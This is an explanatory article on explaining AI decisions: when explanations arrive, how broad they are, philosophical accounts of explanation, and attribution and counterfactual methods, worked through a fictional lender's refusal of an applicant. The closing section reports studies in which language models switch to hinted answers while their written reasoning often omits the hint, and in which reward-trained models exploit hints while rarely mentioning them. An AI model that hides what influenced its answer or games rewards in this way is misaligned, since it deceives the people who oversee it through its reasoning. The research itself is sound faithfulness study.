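# Explaining AI decisions: at the moment of decision, and through introductions, error messages, personalisation notices, help materials and audits

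## Decisions, explanations and when they are given

An explanation of an AI decision gives people understandable reasons and context for an AI system's decision, recommendation or inference, such as refusing a loan, removing a post or choosing the next video. Researchers call the study of such explanations explainability, or explainable AI (XAI). Much of their work concerns moment-of-decision explanations, also called in-the-moment explanations, which are short accounts of a single output that people receive together with that output. People also learn how a system decides from introductions on first use, error messages, help pages and published audits. They may read these long before a decision, long after it, or with no particular decision in mind.

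A story about Navigator, a fictional boating app, illustrates what the short account can and cannot do. It appears in *Advancing Explainability Through AI Literacy and Design Resources* (2023), by Kelley and Woodruff, who are user experience researchers at Google. Britni posts kayaking routes on the app and earns a percentage of the advertising revenue. While paddling down a narrow channel to record a new route, she gets a notification that Navigator has suspended her "Marshy Inlet Trek" over safety concerns and will temporarily hide it from other users. The route is her most popular and lucrative and, in her experience, very safe. She starts to contest the suspension.

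In one sentence, the notice gives the route, the action, the general ground for it, and the fact that the suspension is temporary. Britni cannot tell from it what the hazard is, whether boaters reported it or a model inferred it, whether any person looked at the case, or how long the suspension will last. A few more lines could supply most of that, and a button could let her contest the decision. A notice of any length would still leave open how Navigator judges safety in general, what mistakes it tends to make, and whether it wrongly suspends some kinds of route more often than others. Answering that last question requires comparing many suspensions, so Britni's case alone is not enough.

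She is also in a kayak and has just lost her best source of income on the app. Kelley and Woodruff point out that people may be distressed or in a hurry when they learn of a decision, so it is a bad time to teach them how the product works. Kelley had already told his colleague Grace Wu in an interview that an explanation of a complex system is "too much information to pack into a single moment" (Wu, 2022, *Helping people understand AI*).

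### The 2020 proposal and the three placements

The argument is older than Navigator. Kelley, Zevenbergen and Woodruff (2020), in *Explainability Case Studies*, described explanations at the "moment of decision" as the de facto standard and proposed a broader view, which counts all of the following as explanation:

- the exact, technical explanations that some systems provide at the moment of decision or inference
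- general introductions to an AI system
- reasons given at moments of failure or error
- descriptions of personalisation and of change over time
- help pages and answers to common questions
- design nudges and similar indirect cues
- what audits and investigations find
- campaigns that educate or inform the public
- any other support that helps users understand the decisions AI makes about them

The final entry leaves the list open-ended, since anything that aids understanding qualifies. The paper supports the list with teaching cases rather than experiments. Its five situations involve the Model-U, an imagined self-driving car with deliberately flawed explanations, which workshop participants discuss how to repair. In one, the car has a minor accident and the driver receives a complex, formal explanation that means nothing to them. A later investigation traces the accident to an adversarial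 attack, in which someone manipulates a system's inputs to make it fail. An explanation generated at the moment of the crash, by the system under attack, could hardly have reported that. This invented case shows that an explanation given at the time can miss the cause, but not how often this happens in real products.

By 2023 Kelley and Woodruff had sorted the forms of explanation by where they appear: at the moment of decision, elsewhere in the product, or beyond the product. They would limit explanations at the moment of decision to what a person needs to interpret the decision and respond to it, including a way to contest it. They criticise current notices for including needless detail, using technical language, and describing decisions made for very different reasons in nearly the same words.

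Much of the information removed from the notice appears elsewhere in the product. Suggested moments include onboarding (the introduction people receive when they first use the product), the first use of a feature, errors, "data voids" where the system has little data, positive feedback from the user, a user's challenge to a decision, and summaries such as a weekly review. Explanations can also appear outside the product, in help-centre articles, ethical assessments, public-service videos and school lessons.

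Under this plan, Britni's notice would name the hazard and link to the appeal. She would have learned how Navigator judges safety, and where it tends to err, when she published her first route. Figures on mistaken suspensions would appear in a public report. Kelley and Woodruff expect the early material to make the later notice easier to understand, and they give designers a 22-item rubric of things worth explaining at some point. They draw on their work with product teams and on research into public attitudes, but they report no trial comparing different placements.

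### A lender and an applicant

A second fictional case allows exact checking. A lender scores each loan application with this formula:

Score = 600 + 2 × (income − 40) − 3 × (debt share − 30) − 25 × (missed payments)

Income is in thousands of euros, debt share is debt payments as a percentage of income, and missed payments are those from the past two years. The lender approves applicants who score 580 or more. Someone with an income of 40,000 euros, a debt share of 30% and no missed payments scores 600 and gets the loan.

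Dana has an income of 46,000 euros, a debt share of 38% and one missed payment. Her income adds 12 points, her debt share takes away 24 and the missed payment takes away 25:

600 + 12 − 24 − 25 = 563

She is 17 points short, and the lender refuses her.

A formula this simple barely counts as AI, though Kelley and Woodruff note that most of what they recommend applies to automated decision-making in general. Because the formula is simple, anyone can test an explanation of Dana's refusal for faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what produced the output. If a letter gave her income as the reason, anyone could redo the arithmetic and see that this was wrong. Explanations from technical methods can be tested the same way, whether they divide a score among its inputs (feature attribution) or state what would have had to differ for another result (counterfactual explanation).

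### Timing and scope

An explanation's timing is when it arrives relative to the decision, and its scope is how much it covers, from the whole system down to a single output. People easily confuse the two because descriptions of the whole system tend to come early and reasons for one output tend to come with the output. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) lists them as separate requirements for systems that explain their own behaviour, and defines timing by comparing the time of the explanation with the time of the thing it explains. In the paper's example, Bob tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine and gives up. He later learns from his phone that the order failed because the machine was still in its cleaning cycle. That explanation has the narrowest scope, one failed order, and it comes after the event.

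*Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the design guidebook from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, has the clearest definitions of explanations by scope. A general system explanation describes how the whole system behaves, whatever the input, for example that a plant-identification app uses colour, leaf shape and other factors. A specific output explanation gives the reason for one output for one user, for example that a photograph probably shows poison oak because the plant has certain features. Machine-learning papers, such as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), usually call these global and local explanations.

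Either scope can go with any timing, as the lender's case shows.

| | Whole system | Single output |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the decision** | On its application page the lender lists the three inputs and the threshold of 580. | Dana enters her figures in the lender's online calculator and gets 563. |
| **At the decision** | In the refusal letter the lender describes how it scores all applicants. | In the refusal letter the lender gives Dana's score and the points each input added or took away. |
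| **After the decision** | An auditor publishes approval rates for a year's applicants. | A member of staff rechecks Dana's file after her complaint and writes to her with the result. |

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi drew up a legal version of this grid to establish what a "right to explanation" under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could mean. They combined "system functionality" and "specific decisions" with two timings, *ex ante* (before the decision) and *ex post* (after it). Their example was also credit scoring. Before the decision, the provider can tell an applicant what kinds of data the system considers and what the score is for. Afterwards, it can add her score, the data considered in her case and how they were weighted.

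They left empty the cell for explanations of a specific decision given before it is made. At that stage, they argued, an explanation can "logically address only system functionality", because nobody can know the rationale of a decision that does not yet exist. But they conceded that full disclosure of a simple or linear model makes it possible in principle to predict the rationale. Dana's lender uses such a model, so if it publishes the formula, she can work out her 563 before she applies.

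Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), treated the exception as the general case. They reasoned that a trained model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs give the same output until someone changes the model. A complete explanation of the system, together with a person's data, is therefore enough to determine what the system will do in that person's case. The person has that data or can demand it, so in theory she could run the calculation herself. Selbst and Powles concluded that the distinction of timing does not hold, though they still called the distinction between system and specific decision "broadly useful".

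Their logic is right, but much depends on the word "complete". "We consider income, debts and payment history" is a true general system explanation, but Dana cannot calculate anything from it. Lenders have motives for saying no more than that. Selbst and Powles mention trade secrecy, and *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) mentions the worry that applicants will game a scoring system they understand too well.

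Dana's advance calculation may also be wrong in practice, because it uses the figures she believes to be true. If the lender's file wrongly lists two missed payments, her actual score is 538. She will learn of the error only from an explanation of the output itself or by asking for the file, which she has little reason to do before she is refused.

An explanation can also have a scope between a single decision and the whole system. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, call for "multi-layered explanations", and *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* includes group-based explanations among the layers. The lender could tell everyone with one missed payment that they start from 575 and need at least five points from a higher income or a lower debt share. Dana would learn more from this than from a list of inputs,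 but less than from the calculation of her own score. Averages are riskier because, as Selbst and Powles observe, the average importance of each input explains a good deal to a typical person but nothing to an outlier. Debt share might affect most applicants' scores more than any other input, but knowing that would not help someone who was refused because of three missed payments.

The term "post-hoc" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. Leue and colleagues use "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" for explanations before and after an event. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, as in much of machine learning, a post-hoc method is one that developers apply after training the model. A post-hoc method in this second sense can produce the explanation that Dana receives at the moment of refusal.

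*What goes into an explanation?* from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates outcome-based explanations, which clarify a particular decision, from process-based ones, which demonstrate good governance across a system's design and use. Process-based explanation resembles the whole-system column but differs from it, since the lender could document who approved the formula and how they checked it for bias without disclosing any of its weights.

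The discussion so far treats a decision as happening at a single moment, which suits a loan decision. When an AI agent carries out a plan of many steps, the decision extends over time, and *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) leaves open when to explain it. Explaining the plan in advance helps people prepare but may overload them. Explaining during execution lets them intervene but demands their attention, and explaining afterwards is too late to prevent harm.

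### Decision subjects, users, regulators and the public

Dana is a decision subject, the person a decision is about. A user operates the system or acts on its output. At the lender, the users are staff. Tomsett and colleagues divide users further into operators, who enter data and receive outputs, and executors, who make the decisions. In their own loan scenario, employees who deal with customers are operators, and senior employees are executors because they set the rules for acting on a score.

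One person can fill several roles. A driver using a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision subject at once, and Britni both uses Navigator and is subject to its decisions. The 2020 list ends with support for users who want to understand decisions about themselves. That description fits Britni but not Dana, who never opens the lender's software. Onboarding in that software therefore reaches only the loan officer, and anything Dana is to learn in advance has to be on the application page or somewhere public.

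People in different roles ask different questions. Dana wants to know whether she can challenge the refusal or improve her score. The loan officer wants to know whether the inputs are right and whether to rely on the result. Tomsett and colleagues group regulators with auditors and investigators as "examiners". Regulators often look at past decisions, so they need the lender to have stored its explanations or to be able to regenerate them exactly as they were. If the lender cut the penalty for a missed payment from 25 points to 20 after refusing Dana, an explanation regenerated with the new formula would show a score of 568 instead of the score used to refuse her.

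AI systems also involve people who have no application and no login. Earlier borrowers may have supplied the repayment records from which a lender's model learned, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) calls them data-subjects to distinguish them from the applicant. The public is an even wider group. In the last of the Model-U cases, the car's traffic-avoidance system sends drivers through towns near the highway and causes congestion there. Tomsett and colleagues define a decision subject as anyone whom a decision affects. That would include the residents, but no output is about any of them, and a notice to the driver doesn't help them. At a meeting called by the local council, residents ask for enough information to help write a traffic policy, but the company is unwilling or unable to provide all of it.

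## What counts as an explanation of a decision

The lender could tell Dana many true things connected with its decision to refuse her, such as how many points she lost for a missed payment, who approved the formula, how staff test it for bias, or when the first branch opened. Not all of these facts explain the refusal. Philosophers have given three influential accounts of what it takes to explain an event, and they differ on which of these facts count as explanations.

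### A general rule and the facts of the case

When someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury briefly drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands more than the glass. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that this explains the movement because the movement follows from general laws, such as how much each material expands, together with particular facts about this thermometer. They set four conditions for a sound explanation:

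- The outcome follows logically from the explaining statements.
- Those statements include general laws, and the derivation needs them.
- Observation or experiment can test the statements.
- The statements are true.

Dana's refusal fits the pattern. The rule is the lender's formula and its threshold of 580. The facts are the income, debt share and missed payment in her file. The formula gives her a score of 563, which is below the threshold, so the lender refused her.

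The formula plays the same logical role as a law of nature as long as the lender applies it without exception, even though the lender can change it. If a loan officer may overrule the score, the refusal follows only if the facts include what the officer did. The wording of the facts also matters. If Dana's file wrongly listed two missed payments, the statement "Dana missed two payments" would be false and couldn't explain the refusal, but "Dana's file lists two missed payments" would be true and would also show her where the mistake is.

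Hempel and Oppenheim added that an explanation is fully adequate only if anyone who had the same statements beforehand could have used them to predict the event. Everyday explanations seldom meet this standard. People say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed, though nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. "We refused you because of a missed payment" also falls short, because an applicant with one missed payment, an income of 50,000 euros and a debt share of 30% scores 595 and gets the loan.

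In another respect, the conditions are too easy to meet. "We refuse everyone who scores below 580, and you scored 563" satisfies all four, but Dana learns nothing from it about how she got that score.

### Information about causes

In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis argues that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". He pointed out that a valid derivation can cite a fact that played no part in causing the event. The law that nobody who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant implies that a man who takes them will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. The lender could likewise cite an irrelevant fact by saying "We refuse everyone who applies by phone and scores below 580". If Dana phoned, her refusal follows from this true statement, but phoning made no difference, because the lender also refuses low scorers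 who apply online.

The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, each with causes of its own. Nobody could list them all, so Lewis treated explanation as something people can have more or less of. Hempel had compared an incomplete explanation to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which is of no use until someone finds the treasure. Lewis replied that it is more like one of many coins scattered over the sea floor by a shipwreck, which is worth having and is also a clue to where others may be.

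Some of this information names no cause. Lewis noted that a doctor who says opium brings sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" makes a seemingly empty remark that still rules out a story in which opium is inert and the merchants secretly give each patient a real sedative. Similarly, if the list in "We consider income, debts and payment history" is complete, Dana can infer that her postcode and age were not inputs. That sentence is incomplete by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, but Lewis would count it as a small piece of explanation.

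Lewis also allowed for explaining kinds of events. To explain why struck matches light is to describe what the causal histories of such events have in common. In this sense, a lender can explain its refusals in general before Dana applies.

The drawback is that almost anything qualifies as an explanation. Lewis placed the birth of the driver's grandmother in the causal history of the crash, so the opening of the first branch belongs in the history of Dana's refusal. He declined to draw a line between a bad explanation and no explanation, but he listed ways to explain badly. The information may be false, scant, correct only by luck, already known, about the wrong part of the history or too hard to take in, or it may leave an existing mistake uncorrected.

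### Why this outcome and not another

Many why-questions compare what happened with an outcome that did not, which the philosopher Peter Lipton called the foil in *Making a Difference*. In his account, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another cites a cause that made the difference, usually one with no counterpart in the other case.

| Applicant | Income (euros) | Debt share | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
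|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 46,000 | 38% | 1 | 563 | Refusal |
| Emil | 46,000 | 38% | 0 | 588 | Approval |
| Farah | 46,000 | 32% | 1 | 581 | Approval |

Dana's missed payment explains why the lender refused her but approved Emil. Farah also missed a payment, so that can't explain why she did better than Dana. The explanation there is their different debt shares.

Lewis had proposed that answers to such questions should instead cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lipton objected that this rule allows too many explanations. Dana's missed payment could never have caused a refusal for Farah, so under Lewis's rule it would explain why the lender refused Dana rather than Farah, even though both have the same mark on file.

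Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this work to AI researchers after surveying more than 250 social science publications. He concluded that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect one or two selected causes instead of a complete list. Some of the contrasts he describes are between two times. Suppose the lender approved Dana last year, when the threshold was 560, but refused her this year on the same figures because it had raised the threshold to 580. A breakdown of her points would not explain why the decision changed, but an announcement of the new threshold to all customers would.

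The writer of the refusal letter usually has to guess which contrast Dana has in mind. Contrasting the refusal with approval is still vague, because an income of 54,500 euros, a debt share of 32% or a clean payment record would each have got her the loan.

A full derivation may not tell people what to change, either. Lipton imagined a driver whose car emits black smoke and who is given a complete derivation of the smoke from laws and facts. Many causes of the smoke also keep the engine running, so removing the wrong one could stop the car. The driver needs to know why the car is smoking instead of running normally. Dana's formula is simple enough for her to find useful changes by arithmetic, but she could not do that with a model in which thousands of inputs interact.

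Contrasting an outcome with an alternative is a better standard for explaining refusals than for writing introductions. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another, since people also ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. Someone reading about a product before it has made any decisions may be curious in this way.

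### How much a general description supplies

In Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme, an explanation derives the decision from a rule and the facts of the case. A general introduction can supply the rule, and Dana or her file supplies the facts. Dana can derive her refusal from the published formula, but a bare list of inputs is too vague to serve as the rule because it is compatible with both approval and refusal for someone with her figures.

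The lender could close that gap while keeping its weights secret by announcing that it refuses every applicant who has at least one missed payment, a debt share above 35% and an income of 50,000 euros or less. Under the formula, such an applicant gains at most 20 points for income, loses more than 15 for debt share and loses at least 25 for missed payments, which leaves a score below 580. Dana meets all three conditions, so she can derive her refusal from the announcement without knowing the weights. Emil has no missed payments, so he can derive nothing about his own case. A description is precise enough for a particular reader if it settles that reader's case, even if it leaves other readers' cases open.

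In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) allow for systems that give users enough information to work out an explanation themselves, but consider this clearly less desirable than having the system generate one.

### Four tests

The three accounts, together with the uses people have for explanations, suggest four questions to ask of any material that someone offers as an explanation of a decision:

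- Relevance: does it bear on this decision?
- Faithfulness: does it report what in fact produced the decision?
- Comprehension: can this person understand it?
- Timing: does it arrive while the person can still use it?

A statement is relevant if, added to what the person already knows, it rules out some way the decision could have come about. This standard comes from Lewis's opium example, and it is low. A complete list of inputs barely meets it, but the opening date of the first branch does not, because it rules out none of the ways the refusal could have come about.

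A faithful explanation must cite a reason that is true and that contributed to the decision, as the birth control pills show. Winikoff and colleagues warn that an invented explanation can be worse than none, and they describe how to check a reason by varying it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If Dana applies online instead of by phone, her score stays at 563. If the missed payment is removed, her score rises to 588. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one. That would suit the lender, but Dana wants to know what happened.

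Comprehension depends on the recipient. Miller argues that showing someone a chain of causes they cannot interpret does not count as explaining. A loan officer might understand a table of weights that means nothing to an applicant.

None of the three accounts requires an explanation to come at a particular time. Hempel and Oppenheim regarded the difference between explaining and predicting as purely practical. Timing matters because of how people use explanations. The ICO says people can use the reasons behind a decision to challenge it or to change their behaviour and get a better result. If a letter reaches Dana after the appeal deadline, she can't use it to challenge the decision, but it could still help with her next application.

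Material must be relevant and faithful to explain a decision to anyone. If it is both, but one reader can't understand it or gets it at the wrong time, it may still explain the decision to someone else, such as an auditor.

### Borderline cases

Zevenbergen, Kelley and Woodruff included design nudges in their 2020 list of explanations. A nudge steers people through layout, defaults or cues, and it explains something only if it would look different if the system were different. If the lender makes "Save for later" larger than "Submit" for everyone, applicants may slow down, but they learn nothing about the scoring. If the debt field turns amber above 35%, they learn that debt share counts and roughly what level starts to hurt an application. In an example from Google PAIR, a running app warns people after 6 pm that "our run route recommendations don't include street light data". The warning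 encourages caution, and runners also learn from it that lighting played no part in the choice of route. If that is true, the warning passes all four tests.

An apology alone doesn't explain a decision, because it isn't relevant to why the decision was made. "We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan" doesn't rule out any possible cause of the refusal. "We are sorry, we copied your payment record wrongly" does explain a refusal, but the admission of error would explain it just as well without the apology.

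A confidence score is harder to classify because the same number can have two roles. Suppose a new model estimates a 30% chance that Dana will default, and the lender refuses everyone above 20%. The estimate helped produce the refusal, but it is as shallow an explanation as the bare score of 563. If the number only expresses how sure the model is of its output, it helps a loan officer decide how much to rely on that output but doesn't explain why the model produced it. Miller's survey suggests that people find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with a cause.

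Whether a privacy policy helps explain a decision depends largely on its wording. Google PAIR advises designers to explain what data they collect about a person and why, whether a system uses one person's data or everyone's, and what the person can remove. A lender that writes "we may use data from credit agencies" has not told Dana whether it did so in her case. The sentence can still point her to an agency whose records contain a mistake, but she will probably see it when she applies and need it after she is refused.

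A public-service video about credit scoring may be the easiest of these materials to understand, and it can reach people years before they need a loan. Its weakness is that it isn't faithful to a particular lender's decisions, because the film-makers describe lenders in general. If the presenter says that lenders favour people who have lived at one address for a long time, Dana will wrongly believe that her lender does too. What she learns about scores and thresholds could still help her read the refusal letter.

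### Where official classifications draw the line

The ICO starts from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. It divides explanations of AI decisions into six types, and each type into process-based and outcome-based parts. The six types apply to Dana's lender as follows.

| Type | Process-based part | Outcome-based part |
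|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the lender made sure it could explain its scoring | The 12 points that income added and the 49 that debt share and the missed payment took away |
| Responsibility | Who designed, approved and manages the formula | Whom Dana can ask for a human review, and what happens next |
| Data | Where the data behind the formula came from and how staff checked it | The figures used for Dana and their sources |
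| Fairness | Steps against bias, and test results | Whether a similar applicant of another ethnicity or gender would get the same decision |
| Safety and performance | How accurate the system is and how staff monitor it | Assurance that the system ran reliably on her application |
| Impact | How the lender considered effects on applicants and society | What the refusal means for her and what could have changed it |

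The ICO concedes that responsibility explanations are, strictly speaking, entirely process-based, because they concern governance. It suggests putting some of the data explanation in the privacy notice, and considers impact explanations well suited to being given before the decision. It therefore counts much general information as explanation.

It also describes the primary aim as justifying a particular result to the person affected. Miller distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining it, because a justification shows why the decision is good and need not describe how it came about. Much of the process-based column is justification in his sense. Excellent results in a bias test would give Dana a reason to accept the refusal, but she still would not know what caused it.

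The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) widened its wording between draft and final report. The August 2020 draft called for AI systems to give evidence or reasons "for all their outputs", according to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020). The final report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, calls for evidence or reasons for "outcomes and processes", which allows for accounts of how a system works. Two further principles, "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy", correspond to comprehension and faithfulness. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only with sufficient confidence in its output. None of the four principles concerns when an explanation should be given.

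The engineering association IEEE prefers the word "transparency". *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that IEEE has since ratified (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023). The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. This definition covers relevance, comprehension and much of faithfulness. The draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access. The drafters debated whether giving people a log is enough or whether people need an explanation, which adds an interpretation that may be biased or wrong.

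For users of robots, level 1 requires a manual and level 2 an interactive version of it. Both provide general information, and a product can comply without going further. Level 3 is the first that requires the robot to answer "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires it to answer "what would you do if...?". In the paper's worked example, a fictional robot teddy bear meets levels 1 and 2 for users with a manual for parents and an online guide, but has no function for explaining anything it does.

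Winikoff and colleagues define explanation differently. On their scoresheet, they count information about how a system works and how well it works as global explanation. They classify warnings that sensors are recording bystanders, and test documents for safety certifiers, only under the broader category of transparency.

*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) is stricter. It includes a "contextual" type of explanation for information beyond a system's inputs and output, but every explanation must rest on a particular recommendation by the system. An introduction that Dana reads before she applies would not qualify, even if it contained the whole formula.

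The IEEE draft covers loan recommendation systems and lists five groups: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Applicants like Dana have no group of their own. The lender's staff are the users, so Dana fits best with the public. The public's levels begin with a system identifying itself as a machine and go on to warnings and information about the data it collects, but the "why" question is on the users' scale.

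## Explanations given at the moment of decision

The lender has a few lines in its refusal letter to explain Dana's score of 563, and software can fill them in many ways. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) put the number of explanation algorithms in the hundreds. They noted that developers built many of these to help engineers examine models, so designers have to adapt the output for other people. An applicant is most likely to see a breakdown of the score by input, a ranked list of reasons, or a statement of what would have changed the result. If a language model made the decision, the applicant may also see reasoning that the model wrote.

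### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution requires a reference applicant to compare Dana with. Suppose the lender picks one with an income of 40,000 euros, a debt share of 30% and no missed payments, who scores 600. Dana scores 37 points less, and the attribution divides that difference among the three inputs.

One way to divide it is with Shapley values. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them to share out the proceeds of a joint effort. The calculation turns the reference applicant into Dana one input at a time and records how the score moves. Changing the income takes it from 600 to 612, changing the debt share takes it down to 588, and adding the missed payment takes it to 563. These steps match the points in the lender's own calculation. There are six possible orders for making these changes, and the Shapley value averages over all of them:

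Shapley value of an input = average, over all orders, of (score just after changing the input − score just before)

The order in which the inputs change doesn't affect Dana's figures, because the lender's formula only adds and subtracts. Order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender subtracted another 10 points from anyone with both a debt share above 35% and a missed payment. Dana would then score 553. If the debt share changed first, it would lower her score by 24 points and the missed payment would lower it by 35, because the extra penalty applies only after the second change. In the opposite order, the missed payment would lower it by 25 and the debt share by 34. Each order is equally common, so the average reductions are 29 points for debt share and 30 for the missed payment.

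Shapley values always add up to the whole difference between the two applicants' scores, but calculating them can take a lot of computation. With three inputs there are eight ways to mix Dana's values with the reference values. With thirty there are more than a billion, so software often has to use only a sample. Some mixtures may also describe people who could not exist, such as a person whose loan payments exceed their income, and the model then has to score an applicant unlike any in its training data.

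A local surrogate model takes another route. It is a simple model that imitates the complicated one, but only for cases close to Dana's. The best-known method, LIME, works roughly like this:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of Dana's application.
2. Run the lender's model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble her real application.
4. Fit a simple formula to the results and read off its weights.

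On the lender's original formula, a surrogate would recover the true weights exactly, because the formula is simple. With the extra 10-point penalty, the result depends on how much the copies differ from Dana's case. If they keep her missed payment and vary her debt share only between 36% and 40%, the surrogate shows each percentage point lowering the score by 3 points. A straight line fitted with equal weights to the scores at 30%, 34%, 38%, 42% and 46% gives 3.75 points, because that range includes the jump at 35%. Dana would need to know the range to interpret either number.

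*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes LIME and SHAP (a popular method based on Shapley values) as simple models fitted to predict a complex model's behaviour in a small region. On this view, an attribution is faithful to the extent that it accurately predicts the complex model's behaviour in that region.

### Ranked reasons and the reference applicant

Lenders often shorten an attribution to a ranked list, as in the adverse action notices that US lenders send after refusing credit. To make this list from Dana's figures, the software drops the inputs that raised her score, sorts the rest by how many points they took off, and replaces each with a stock phrase called a reason code. Dana's missed payment comes first with 25 points, her debt share comes second with 24, and her income doesn't appear.

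The one-point lead depends on the reference applicant. The lender can reverse the order by choosing a different reference applicant, without changing its formula, its threshold or anything in Dana's file.

| Reference applicant | Income | Debt share | Missed payment | Dana's top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 euros, 30%, none missed (scores 600) | +12 | −24 | −25 | Missed payment |
| 40,000 euros, 28%, none missed (scores 606) | +12 | −30 | −25 | Debt share |
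| 60,000 euros, 30%, none missed (scores 640) | −28 | −24 | −25 | Income |

Each row adds up correctly to Dana's 563. Her income helps her in the first two rows, but it is the main thing against her in the last, where the reference applicant is well paid. If the lender prints only the top reason, Dana will read about her missed payment, her debts or her income, depending on the choice of reference applicant, which she never sees.

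In Lipton's terms, the reference applicant is the foil, so each row answers a different question about why Dana scored lower than someone else. All three lists are faithful answers, but Dana can't tell which question the lender answered unless the letter names the foil. The foil can also shift by accident. If the lender uses the average applicant as its reference, Dana's top reason could change from one year to the next because different people applied.

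An applicant who just reaches 580 would be easier to defend as a reference than some others, because the comparison would be relevant to the refusal. But many combinations of income, debt and missed payments score 580, so the lender would still have to choose one. Printing the reference values beside the reasons takes a single line and shows Dana what the lender compared her with.

A ranked list also doesn't show whether fixing the top problem would be enough to change the decision. Goran has an income of 40,000 euros, a debt share of 44% and two missed payments, which give him a score of 508. Compared with the first reference applicant, he loses 50 points for his missed payments and 42 for his debt share. Without the missed payments he would score 558, and the lender would still refuse him.

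### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation starts from the threshold instead of a reference applicant. The software searches for changes to Dana's application, preferably small, that would raise her score to 580 or more. She would reach 588 with no missed payment, or 581 with a debt share of 32%. Neither result depends on which reference applicant the lender uses, because the calculation uses only Dana's data, the formula and the threshold.

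Dana could also get the loan through a combination of changes, such as an income of 50,000 euros with a debt share of 35%, which gives a score of exactly 580. Before the software can identify the smallest change, the lender has to decide how many euros of income count as much as one percentage point of debt or one missed payment. The scoring formula doesn't provide this comparison, because it measures how each change affects the score, not how hard the change would be for Dana.

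She can't undo a missed payment, although it will stop counting once it is more than two years old. To lower her debt share to 32% on her present income, she would have to cut her debt payments by 230 euros a month. She can plan for that, but only if the lender keeps its formula and threshold. If it raised the threshold to 590 before she reapplied, her score of 581 would no longer be enough.

A counterfactual can also involve an input that counted in Dana's favour. Her income added 12 points compared with the original reference applicant's, so it would not appear in any list of reasons for refusal based on that comparison. A higher income would still have secured the loan. The attribution better explains what lowered her score, while the counterfactual is more useful for deciding what to do next.

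### Reasoning written by a language model

The methods described so far compute an explanation from the way a model behaves. A language model can instead write one as ordinary text. Many current models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they give an answer. If the lender replaced its formula with such a model, it could send Dana a paragraph comparing her income with her debts. The paragraph might be easier to read than a table of points, but Dana could no longer check it by redoing the arithmetic.

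Researchers test whether these explanations are faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer in their test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. In another experiment, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

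Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He ran 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference between models.

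Models acknowledged some kinds of influential hints much more often than others. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. Someone who reads the reasoning to catch undue influence is therefore more likely to spot the use of a leaked answer key than deference to an expert.

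These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. For Young's main figures, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which accepted certain key phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of other models, gave an average of 82.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve models under the second procedure, with 98.9%, but seventh under the main one, with 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The figures are stronger evidence that omissions are common than of their exact rate.

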